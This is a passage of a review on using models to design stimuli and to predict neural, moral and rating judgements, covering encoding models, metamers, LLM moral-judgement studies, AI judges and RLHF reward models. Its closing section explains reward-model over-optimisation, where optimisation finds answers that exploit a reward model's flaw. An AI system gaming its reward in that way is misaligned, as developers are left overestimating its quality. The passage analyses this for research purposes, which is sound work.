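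Bracher, Intes and Radev (2026), in *Inverting Foundation Models of Brain Function with Simulation-Based Inference*, estimated properties of text from the brain activity that TRIBE v2 predicted for it. They had language models write news headlines with specified levels of six properties, including emotional tone and formality, and used TRIBE v2 to predict the brain's response to hearing them. Another network learned to estimate the six levels from the predicted activity. It succeeded, but was less accurate on headlines by a language model whose writing it had not trained on. TRIBE v2 computes its predictions from the headlines without scanner noise, so the result does not show that the same properties could be recovered from a real person's scan.

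## Stimuli designed with models and tested on living subjects

Bladon and Bent's images still need to be tested on living subjects. Other researchers have presented stimuli designed with a model to people or animals and measured the response. This is a harder test of the model than predicting responses to new photographs, which are usually closer to its training data.

### Following the gradient

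Training a network means adjusting its parameters while the pictures stay the same. To design a stimulus, researchers keep the parameters fixed and adjust the picture. For each pixel, they calculate how quickly the predicted response f would rise if that pixel became brighter. The list of these rates is the gradient, and each step adds a small multiple of it, η, to the picture:

new picture = old picture + η × gradient of f

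Suppose a picture has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the model predicts a response of 20 − (x₁ − 4)² − (x₂ − 1)². At (0, 0) the predicted response is 3 and the gradient is (8, 2). Each step adds η times the gradient to the picture. With η = 0.1, the first step moves it to (0.8, 0.2), where the predicted response is 9.1, and the second to (1.44, 0.36), where it is 13.0. Further steps approach the maximum of 20 at (4, 1). Real pictures have thousands of pixels, but backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes the whole gradient at once. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* (2019) started from random noise and used this method to push a neuron's predicted firing rate to a chosen level.

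An unrestricted search often produces patterns that don't resemble recognizable objects. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (2023) avoids this by placing an image generator in front of an encoding model. The generator turns a category and a list of random numbers into a realistic picture, and the search adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels. This keeps the pictures realistic but limits the search to images the generator can make.

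### Driving neurons in monkeys and mice

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo tested such stimuli on monkeys in 2019. They recorded from V4, a middle stage of the visual system, while three monkeys viewed 640 pictures of objects on natural backgrounds. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* describes these data. They modelled each recording site using the internal activity of AlexNet, an early object-recognition network, then synthesised patterns that the models predicted would strongly excite chosen sites. According to the review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, neurons' responses in experiments of this kind matched the predictions.

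In the same year, Walker and colleagues synthesised the most exciting image for individual neurons in the mouse visual cortex. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to find which changes to that image a neuron tolerates. On the first day, awake mice saw 5,100 photographs while a microscope recorded thousands of neurons. Overnight, the researchers trained networks to predict the responses. For each neuron, they synthesised the most exciting image and 20 others that differed as much as possible from one another but were predicted to evoke at least 85 percent of the maximum response. The next day, they showed these images to the same mice.

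Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75 percent of the response to the best image. Images that differed from the best one by the same amount, but in random directions, produced much weaker responses, so the model had identified specific changes that the neurons tolerate. The researchers also learned from the model that many neurons required a fixed, coarse pattern in one part of their field of view but responded to a fine texture in the other part even when the texture shifted. Ordinary photographs would rarely have revealed this, since only 0.006 percent of 41 million photograph patches had predicted responses as strong as those to the synthesised images.

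Researchers can also run such a search without a model of the neuron. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), monkeys saw generated pictures for a tenth of a second each, and the firing rate of a real neuron determined which pictures came next. Errors in a model's predictions cannot affect this search, but every step takes recording time, whereas a search on a model can run thousands of steps overnight.

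### Sentences that raise or lower brain activity

Words can't be adjusted in tiny steps as pixels can, so Tuckute and colleagues mainly chose from existing sentences. They used their encoding model to predict the response of the brain's language areas to about 1.8 million sentences, then selected the 250 with the highest predictions and the 250 with the lowest. Three people who had not contributed to the training data read these sentences mixed in with 1,000 ordinary ones. Compared with the response to the ordinary sentences, the response was 85.7 percent higher for the sentences with the highest predictions and 97.5 percent lower for those with the lowest.

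In a second experiment, four other people read the sentences in blocks of one kind. The response was 12.9 percent higher for sentences meant to raise it and 56.6 percent lower for those meant to suppress it. Both effects kept their direction, but their size depended heavily on the experimental design. Predictions were weaker for single sentences than for group averages. They correlated with the measured responses at 0.43 across all 1,500 sentences and 0.30 across the ordinary ones.

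The sentences predicted to produce high activity were odd, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will." Those predicted to produce low activity were plain, such as "We were sitting on the couch." Tuckute and colleagues found that the response depended strongly on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was, so someone picking strange sentences without a model might also have raised activity. The experiment does not establish how much the model added, because it compared the model's choices with ordinary sentences, not with sentences picked for being strange.

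The researchers also followed the gradient to turn random sentences into new ones, and tested these on two people. The sentences meant to raise the response did so by 57 percent, but those meant to lower it failed. Many of the new sentences resembled lists of words, and the encoding model's training data contained no such lists.

### New kinds of stimuli for the mouse cortex

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) tested a model on designed patterns of kinds absent from its training data. They trained the model's shared core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching natural videos. For each new mouse, they kept the core fixed and fitted only the parts that account for the animal's viewpoint, its running and pupil size, and what each of its neurons responds to.

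The model then predicted responses to still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving dots and moving noise. With 16 minutes of video from a new mouse, the median correlation between predicted and measured responses to the striped patches was above 0.55 after adjustment for noise. Models trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour of video to do as well. For the 11 percent of neurons with the strongest predicted preference for lines at a particular angle, the predicted and measured angles typically differed by 4 degrees.

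Researchers can use such a model to continue an experiment after the animal has died. In the MICrONS project, researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse, then sliced the tissue to map the connections between them. The model can still predict how those neurons would have responded to a new stimulus, but nobody can check the prediction in that mouse, so confidence in it has to come from tests on other mice.

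### Choosing where to stimulate the brain

A model can also help researchers decide where in the brain to apply an electric current. In *Model-guided microstimulation steers primate visual behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025), two monkeys with electrodes in a late stage of the visual system saw a picture and chose which of two others matched it. The researchers modeled this with a network whose units lie on a simulated sheet of brain tissue, with similar units close together. A simulated current raises activity at one point, and the effect shrinks with distance d in proportion to exp(−d/λ), where λ is the distance at which 37 percent of the effect remains. They used the network to find the combinations of pictures and electrode sites where the current should change the monkey's choice most.

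In the first experiment, the predicted shifts in choice correlated with the actual shifts at 0.58 in one monkey and 0.53 in the other. On average, however, the current did not shift choices significantly in the intended direction. These results can both hold because a constant gap between predicted and actual shifts does not affect the correlation.

A second experiment, with more sites to choose from, did produce a significant average shift (p = 0.043), but the correlation with the model's predictions fell to 0.09. It involved only one monkey, because the signal from the other's electrodes had deteriorated. Mehrer and colleagues also had no time to test randomly chosen sites and pictures, which might have worked just as well. The claim in the title that the model "steers" behaviour therefore rests on one result in one animal. Neither experiment showed both an average shift in choices and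 successful predictions of which combinations of site and picture would shift them most.

### Stimuli that a network cannot tell apart

Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but that a system treats as the same. For example, two mixtures of wavelengths can look like the same colour to people because the eye has only three types of colour sensor. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, synthesised metamers for networks. They started with noise and adjusted it by gradient descent to bring the activity it produced at one stage of the network closer to that produced by a natural picture or sound. In these networks each stage receives only what earlier stages pass on, so a match at one stage ensures a match at all later stages and in the final answer.

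If people ignore the same differences as the network, they should recognise the metamer as the same kind of object. People sorted the pictures into 16 categories, where guessing would be right 6 percent of the time. They recognised metamers from early stages, but their accuracy fell almost to chance for those from the latest stages of standard vision networks. Many of these late-stage pictures looked like noise, although the network still classified them correctly. Metamers from the late stages of two speech-recognition networks were also much harder for people to recognise than those from earlier stages.

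Networks trained without labels had the same mismatch, so training on labelled pictures was not the cause. The mismatch also persisted in networks trained to rely less on texture. Training networks to resist small, deliberately misleading changes made their metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural pictures. Across 26 vision networks, how recognisable the metamers were was not significantly related to how well the network predicted brain activity. Standard brain benchmarks had therefore failed to detect the problem, and three of the networks had ranked first, second and fourth on one such benchmark.

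When people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually could not either. Each network therefore seems insensitive to some differences that people and other networks respond to. This fits Chen and Bonner's finding that most dimensions of a network's activity are specific to that network.

A network can pass the metamer test without resembling human vision. One that output every pixel unchanged would pass, because its only metamers would be exact copies of the original, which people would recognise. Failing is more informative, although Feather and colleagues note that a feature in a failing network may still be one of several that people use.

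Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, measured more directly which differences people miss. They changed a photograph along directions taken from a network's features. People briefly compared each changed version with the original, and their answers determined the size of the next change, until it was barely noticeable. People were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than in its late ones. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches people less well at early stages, whereas Feather and colleagues found the largest mismatch at late stages. The two studies measured different things, since a person may notice that a picture has changed and still recognise the object in it.

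### Stimuli on which models disagree

If two networks classify almost every photograph correctly, more photographs will barely distinguish them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, synthesised pictures that two networks classify differently, so that at least one of them has to be wrong about what people see. For a picture that network A should classify as a 7 and network B as a 3, they maximised the smallest of four numbers:

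min{ P_A(7), 1 − P_A(3), P_B(3), 1 − P_B(7) }

Here P_A(7) is the probability that network A gives to the picture containing a 7. If A gives 0.95 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, while B gives 0.10 to a 7 and 0.90 to a 3, the score is 0.90. If both networks give 0.95 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, the score is 0.05. The researchers started from noise and followed the gradient of a smoother version of this score.

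Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these pictures and in 100 ordinary images of handwritten digits. When both networks had learned only to assign labels, the pictures often looked meaningless to people, which was evidence against both networks. The best of nine models had a separate network for each digit that learned what examples of that digit look like, and the model classified a picture by how well each network could account for it. In a second experiment, 60 people judged small pictures of animals and vehicles, and the best of seven models had again learned something about the pictures themselves as well as their labels.

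No model reached the noise ceiling in either experiment. On the ordinary pictures alone, other models predicted people's judgements best, so the ranking depended on which pictures the researchers used. Avitan and Golan build on this method by suggesting that people be tested on pictures the models disagree about. But such a test cannot reveal an error that all the models share, because the models would agree on the pictures that expose it.

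### Outlines that nobody drew

Visual illusions are a related test, although psychologists designed them long before these networks existed. In a Kanizsa figure, shapes with pieces missing make people see the edges of a larger shape that isn't drawn. In *Seeing what is not there*, Salvatella, Farndale Wright and Clayton (November 2026) trained networks to outline coloured shapes, then tested them on Kanizsa figures.

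All the networks found about 95 percent or more of the real shapes, but the best found only 27.8 percent of the illusory ones. That network had also learned to fill in the hidden parts of partly covered objects, and a similar network without this training found 16.2 percent. Removing the connections that combine information about the whole scene with finer detail reduced the best network's score to 3.3 percent. When the researchers instead left the part already trained on photographs unchanged, the score rose to 61.8 percent.

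Even so, the networks did not respond to the illusion as people do. The best network in the main experiment found 62 percent of illusory hexagons but only 5 percent of triangles and 4 percent of squares, the shapes that most earlier studies used. Salvatella and colleagues did not test people or animals and relied on earlier evidence that people see these shapes. Their results suggest which connections might matter in a brain, but establishing that would require an experiment on a brain.

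### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

A model can produce an image that excites a neuron even if it is right about only some of the changes that raise the neuron's response. But producing a metamer that people recognise requires the model to be right about every change it treats as irrelevant, because the search starts from noise and leaves those aspects of the picture random.

Suppose people recognise a cat by its outline and eyes, while a network uses the outline and fur. If a neuron responds to outlines, the network can correctly predict that a sharper outline will excite it. But the network's metamer of a cat photograph only has to match the photograph's outline and fur, so it may lack the eyes that people use to recognise a cat.

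The number of possible mismatches is enormous. ResNet50, a widely used vision network, typically converts 150,528 pixel values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) into 2,048 numbers near its output. If this conversion were linear, at least 148,480 independent changes to the picture would leave those numbers unchanged. People also ignore many changes, but training a network on photographs does little to make it ignore the same ones, because most of these changes produce images that no camera would record.

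Ding and colleagues' model predicted which image changes a mouse neuron tolerates, but only for one neuron at a time. When the researchers used the activity of the whole recorded population to distinguish between a neuron's varied images, they succeeded about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, because other neurons respond to changes that one neuron tolerates. A model can therefore correctly predict what each of several neurons tolerates without predicting what the animal as a whole fails to notice.

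### An equivalent test for simulated respondents

The forecasts for the Baltimore survey and for unpublished experiments tested simulated respondents on new material, but people had written the questions and messages. This resembles Wang and colleagues' test of the mouse model on standard patterns. To match the neural control studies more closely, researchers would use the simulated respondents to choose the material, then test it on people.

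Given the difficulties Tuckute and colleagues had with the gradient, it may be better to search through readable text. Researchers could have a language model write 1,000 messages about a policy, then use simulated respondents to predict how much each message would change support. They would register the predictions and randomly assign real people to read messages with the highest predictions, messages with the lowest, messages chosen by experienced campaigners, or no message. Comparing the top messages with the campaigners' choices would test whether the model improves on ordinary judgement, since a message can work even if the model doesn't. Selecting the highest predictions favours overestimates, so the predicted effects of the top messages will usually be too large, just as the best of many configurations looks more accurate than it is.

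Researchers could also look for controversial questions, on which two models make very different predictions. If one model predicts that 70 percent of people will say yes and another predicts 35 percent, about 33 respondents are enough to put each prediction two standard errors from the midpoint. If the predictions are 52 and 48 percent, the same separation takes 2,500 respondents. Controversial questions would therefore let researchers find out which model is better with far fewer respondents. But Bang and colleagues found that language models tend to be wrong in the same direction, so this method would miss many of the errors that matter.

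A survey version of the metamer test needs only one model. The researcher looks for two wordings for which the model predicts the same answers, then gives each wording to a random half of a human sample. Suppose the model predicts 60 percent support for both a "charge" and a "tax" on plastic bags. If 60 percent of people support the charge but only 48 percent support the tax, the model fails to capture a difference in wording that affects people's answers. With 500 people in each half, a gap that large would be nearly four times its standard error.

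The same test works on persona prompts that differ in one trait. Wang, Shan and Ku's study of inequality reports something close to such a failure. Most of its main models gave nearly the same answers for simulated Black and White respondents to a question on which real Black and White respondents differed.

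## Predicting moral judgements

An AI system meant to act on human values would at least need to know what people consider right and wrong. Researchers test whether language models can predict this by having people and models rate the same short descriptions of behaviour.

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, July 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people on 464 scenarios from five earlier papers. The scenarios ranged from shouting at a waiter or taking another driver's parking space to pulling a person out of the path of a car. GPT-3.5 first received 16 other scenarios as examples, and its ratings then correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings. The researchers checked whether GPT-3.5 had memorised scenarios, and they called the result "just one anecdote". They suggested that moral judgements may be unusually easy to predict because they depend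 on features that a text often makes obvious, such as whether someone acted intentionally and whether there was a vulnerable victim.

### What a correlation between averages hides

In the invented example below, ten people and a model rate four actions from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral).

| | Ten people's ratings | Their average | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a stranger into traffic | ten at −4 | −4 | −4 |
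| Helping a dying patient to end their life | five at −4, five at 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wearing a green hat | ten at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Giving blood | ten at 4 | 4 | 4 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 1. But the model gives the same rating to an act that divides people completely and an act that nobody minds, and no person gave the first act that rating. The 2023 paper warned that models tend to reduce many views to a single typical opinion.

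A wide range of scenarios also raises the correlation, as a wide range of treatment effects does. A high correlation on scenarios that range from cruelty to rescue is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict the answers to questions where people's average judgements are close together.

Correlation also does not measure whether a model's ratings are too extreme. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared 940 people's ratings of 60 situations with those of GPT-4o and the version of GPT-3.5 from the 2023 study. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions too favourably and bad ones too harshly. One model used only nine different scores and the other 16, while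 the human ratings took 57 different values.

### Scenarios written after training

A model might do well on published scenarios because its training data contained similar text. To test this, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, reworded 30 of the scenarios, changing only a few words but much of the meaning. Four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original versions, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. For example, people approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.6) and disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35), but GPT-4o-mini rated both at about 3.8. Centaur, the model trained on human choices, did no better than the Llama model it was built from.

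Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, replied that some of the reworded scenarios made little sense, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. They wrote 72 new scenarios that changed the meaning of the originals but remained coherent, and collected ratings from 727 Americans. GPT-5's correlation with the average ratings was 0.95 on the new scenarios and 0.98 on the originals. GPT-4o-mini, which both teams tested, reached 0.94 on the new scenarios but only 0.53 on Schröder and colleagues' reworded ones, so the choice of model does not explain the disagreement.

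Confusing wording explains part of the models' worse performance on the reworded scenarios. In the 2026 reanalysis, the models' errors were 1.08 points larger on Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios than on the originals. Adjusting for how confusing people found the scenarios and how much they disagreed reduced the gap to 0.44 points, which was no longer statistically significant. But with only 30 scenarios, the 95 percent interval ran from −0.21 to 1.08, so a large gap may remain. The average human ratings also covered a narrower range after rewording, which by itself lowers a correlation. Confusing wording doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini missed the important change in the scenario about rightfully convicted prisoners, which is clearly worded.

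The new scenarios are good evidence that models can predict average judgements of coherent, unfamiliar situations, but weaker evidence that those predictions are precise. GPT-5's typical error on these scenarios was about one point on the nine-point scale, while the averages from two random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.23 points.

### Predicting how people disagree

Everyday dilemmas are often less clear-cut. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected dilemmas posted on a Reddit forum between July and December 2024, after the training cutoff of the GPT models they tested. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts and discarded any that it still identified as coming from the forum, leaving 1,618. They then compared the share of commenters who judged the behaviour acceptable with the share of times a model did so when asked repeatedly.

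The GPT models were off by 25 percentage points on average. They did well when nearly all commenters agreed, but were off by about 34 points when commenters were almost evenly split. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would show the same pattern, because it would be off by 5 points when 95 percent of people agree and by 45 points when 55 percent do. Persona prompts did not help, and pooling several models reduced the average error only to 22 points. Prompts that listed the values people commonly mention on similar topics helped more, but making those lists required human comments.

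Part of the error comes from treating repeated answers as a sample of people. Dillion and colleagues (2026) compared this method with asking the model what share of people would choose each rating. They measured the mismatch as the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted distribution to match the human one. For GPT-5 on the moral scenarios, asking for shares reduced the mismatch from 54 to 27 percent. For GPT-4.1 on 36 questions about family and gender roles from the International Social Survey Programme, pooled across 32 countries, it reduced the mismatch from 52 to 13 percent.

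A model can therefore predict disagreement better than its own verdicts suggest, although a mismatch of 27 percent is still large. GPT-5 was also only moderately good at identifying which scenarios divide people most, with a correlation of 0.53 between its estimated spread and the real one. It reported less confidence on scenarios where people disagreed, but its confidence was unrelated to how far its own rating was from the human average, so a user could not rely on that confidence to find the wrong predictions.

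### Inaction and the answer "no"

People often judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency called omission bias. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models' answers favoured inaction more strongly than people's did, and were also more altruistic in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good.

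Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", however the researchers phrased the question. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, people's answers to a question and its reverse were inconsistent by an average of 4.6 percentage points, according to 404 Media. For the four models, the figure ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

Averaging the results from a question and its reverse removes the bias towards "no", just as averaging over answer orders removes a preference for one position, but it does not remove omission bias. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether a nurse should report a colleague's mistake and, in a separate session, whether she should keep quiet about it. Keeping quiet is the inactive choice under both wordings, so a model that favours inaction will lean towards it in both sessions. The researcher needs human answers for comparison to detect that bias.

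Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots and concluded that this training probably causes both biases. Their result fits Binz and colleagues' finding that training models as assistants makes them worse at predicting human choices.

### Trade-offs in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) gave these dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Like people, the models generally preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but they tended to be more uncompromising.

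*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended the test to many more models and scored nine preferences, including those for the young over the elderly and pedestrians over passengers. Each score is the difference a characteristic makes to the chance of being spared. If people spare the larger group 75 percent of the time and the smaller group 25 percent, the score for group size is 0.5. A model that always spares the larger group scores 1, so it has the same preference as people but twice as strongly.

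Many models shared people's preferences for saving humans and saving more lives. Some reversed other human preferences, and some showed the same preference more strongly, exceeding the human score by more than about 0.3. An exaggerated preference matters when two considerations conflict, such as when the larger group is crossing illegally. People may be divided on such a case while the model gives the same answer every time.

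These scores can also depend on how researchers label the options. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' responses. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements "cannot be upheld". Their result casts doubt on the exact preferences reported for any one model, especially where researchers tried only one format.

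### Which people the predictions fit

In 2023, Atari and colleagues reported that models often poorly match the judgements of people outside the WEIRD societies that psychologists mostly study. Newer results on family values only partly fit this pattern. Dillion and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 predicted average answers best in the United States and Italy and worst in Greece and Japan, but it also did badly in France and Denmark. Llama 3.3 did best in India and South Africa. Across all countries and questions, the correlation with average answers was 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama, well below the figures for the American moral scenarios.

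*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found large differences between models. One Gemma model's judgements had strong positive correlations with international survey results in many countries, while the correlations for some large Llama models were near zero or negative. A model's success in one country is therefore poor evidence of how well it will do in another country, or of how well another model will do.

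A model can also predict a country's average moral judgements well but individuals' judgements poorly. When Llama was given individuals' demographic details, its answers correlated with theirs at only 0.28. It predicted averages best in India and South Africa, which were among the countries where it predicted individuals worst.

Some model errors depend on the type of moral concern. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models rate violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people do, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was largest for loyalty. In a similar error in 2023, GPT-3.5 did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, though people did. Atari told PsyPost that liberals and conservatives also misjudge each other's moral values in predictable ways, so researchers should compare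 a model's predictions about a group with outsiders' guesses as well as with the group's own answers.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, asked people and models for a verdict and a reason on 500 moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority's verdict 88 to 89 percent of the time. In one question, a driver refused to pay a toll because he had stolen the car. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three human annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong.

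On questions about duties and excuses, these three models gave "morally wrong" as the main reason 57 percent of the time, while people most often chose "irrelevant". People also mentioned promise-keeping more often than the models did. The evidence is limited because only five people from similar backgrounds supplied the human answers, and they often disagreed with each other about reasons. On this type of question, two people gave the same main reason 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a person and a model.

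Russo and colleagues found a similar narrowing in a much larger set of comments. The models' ten most-mentioned values made up 82 percent of their value mentions, compared with 35 percent for people's top ten. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), models judged whistleblowing much as people did but attributed different motives to those involved.

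The reason a model or a person gives for a verdict may not be what produced it. But different reasons can lead to different verdicts when the facts change. If the driver had borrowed the car, someone who considered the theft irrelevant would still expect him to pay, while someone who objected only to the theft would no longer object.

### Whether predicting averages is enough

Dillion and colleagues (2026) argue that models capture moral judgement better than critics think when researchers ask the right questions. The correlations on new scenarios support this claim for average judgements, and the improvement from asking for shares supports it for disagreement among people. GPT-5 also predicted which scenarios people would find confusing, with a correlation of 0.81, so researchers could use it to improve a questionnaire before showing it to anyone.

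Russo and colleagues object that predictions are least accurate on contested dilemmas, where people are most likely to want advice. Their evidence comes from the verdicts a model gives, whereas the most favourable evidence comes from its estimates of what other people would say. Both findings can hold for the same model, because it may give nearly every user the verdict that an action is acceptable and still estimate, when asked, that 40 percent of people would disagree.

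Current predictions are therefore accurate enough to separate actions that most people condemn from actions that most people praise, at least in the United States, but not to establish what a divided public thinks. If 52 percent of people accept a practice, an error of three points can reverse the predicted majority, and errors on contested questions are usually much larger.

### Stated and considered judgements

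Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations mainly test whether models match human judgements of carefully chosen scenarios. Such a test measures what people say about a short text, which may differ from what they do. Someone may say that keeping a lost wallet is very wrong and still keep one. The 2023 paper therefore described models as unsuitable for studying behaviour such as littering.

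A quick verdict can also differ from the view a person would hold after learning more and considering objections. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes the preferences people reveal in their choices from those they would have under ideal conditions. The two might differ in cases of omission bias. Some people who at first prefer inaction may change their minds when they consider who is harmed by it, while others may decide that the distinction between acting and not acting matters. A model that predicted everyone's first answer perfectly would not show who would change their minds.

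Researchers could test whether a model predicts considered moral judgements by having people judge a dilemma, discuss the best arguments on each side and judge it again a week later. If approval fell from 60 to 40 percent, a model that predicted 60 percent would have matched people's initial stated judgements but not their considered ones. To pass the test, it would have to predict the 40 percent figure before the discussion took place.

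## Simulated human judgement in training and governing AI

Developers already train AI systems on predictions of human judgement, because asking people about every answer would be too slow and expensive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A reward model, usually a language model with a single score as its output, learns to predict their choices. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is:

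1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

When a reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, it predicts a 73 percent chance that a human rater would prefer the first. A two-point lead raises that chance to 88 percent. Developers then train an assistant to give high-scoring answers, using the reward model in place of raters to judge answers that no rater will read.

AI feedback replaces the human raters too. In Anthropic's original 2022 version, a model compared answers for harmlessness using about 16 written principles, while people still compared them for helpfulness (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) extended the method to helpfulness and to summaries. People liked the resulting systems as much as those trained on human feedback, and the systems trained on AI feedback did better on harmlessness.

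In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude that explains the model's intended values at length instead of listing principles. Claude uses it to rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later models on the rankings. An AI rater that applies a document in this way is wrong when it misapplies the document, even if most people would have liked its choice, whereas a rater that predicts human preferences is wrong only when people would have chosen differently.

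### How closely AI judges agree with people

Researchers also use simulated raters to try out training methods. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) described an early system with 13 simulated raters, built from OpenAI models and varied prompts. The simulated raters matched the majority of three crowdworkers 65 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for another crowdworker. They also ranked AI systems in almost the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.98.

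Some newer AI judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average κ of 0.80 between people grading the accuracy of answers, and 0.78 to 0.82 for the models it classes as human-like. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an AI judge deciding whether a response broke a given rule agreed with people 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent between people. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 made the same choice as people in 64 and 65 percent of cases when comparing research ideas. People agreed with one another in 44 percent of cases (95 percent interval, 30 to 58).

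Some comparisons overstate a model's reliability relative to people because they score the model against the pooled answer of several people but score people against one another individually. Suppose every rater independently picks the better of two answers 80 percent of the time. Two raters then agree 68 percent of the time. The majority of three raters is right 90 percent of the time, so a model as accurate as one rater agrees with that majority 74 percent of the time and looks six points more reliable than a person. A fairer test also scores each person against the pooled answer of the others.

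*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to three sets of ratings from software engineering. The best LLM judges from the original studies all fell below the human baseline overall. GPT-4-turbo had seemed better than people at judging the content of code summaries that people disagreed about, but a human rater put in its place showed the same apparent advantage. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on these results.

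Agreement also depends on which people supply the ratings. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model did, and making the model 64 times larger did not close the gap. Using several models as judges may not help either. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in AI answers, eight models voting together predicted human preferences less well than one small model trained on such preferences.

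*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a rule for when a model may replace human raters. The rule compares the model with each rater in turn, allows for the model's lower cost, and accepts the model if it beats at least half of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to data in which different people rated different items. Any test based on agreement will miss errors that the model and the raters share. For example, Dubois and colleagues found that both crowdworkers and simulated raters preferred longer answers.

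### When a system is optimised against a prediction

A reward model can predict ratings of ordinary answers well and still mislead a developer who uses it to find the best one. Suppose the model scores 100 answers whose true values are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Its errors are independent of the true values and have the same distribution. Each score is the true value plus the error, so the scores have a variance of 2, and the highest of the 100 averages about 3.5.

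The true value of that option is much lower, because a high score usually comes partly from a favourable error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for averages of zero is:

average true value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

Here it halves the score of about 3.6, so the chosen option is worth about 1.8 on average and the developer overestimates the result by about 1.8. The truly best option is worth about 2.5, so the developer also misses about 0.7 of what was available.

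Choosing from more options still helps in this example, because the true value rises along with the score. The true value would fall only if the model made a different kind of error. Suppose each option also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting a flaw in the model, which gives it a score of 10 although its true value is −2.

| Number of options | Best score without the flaw | True value without the flaw | True value with the flaw |
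|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −0.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | −2.0 |

A flaw that affects only 0.1 percent of ordinary answers would barely show up in a test on those answers. A search through 10 options will almost never find it, but a search through 10,000 almost always will.

### Measured over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured this effect with a large "gold" reward model in place of people, which let them know the true value of every answer. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The true reward first rose and then fell. When they picked the best of n answers, it followed this formula:

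true reward = d(α − βd)

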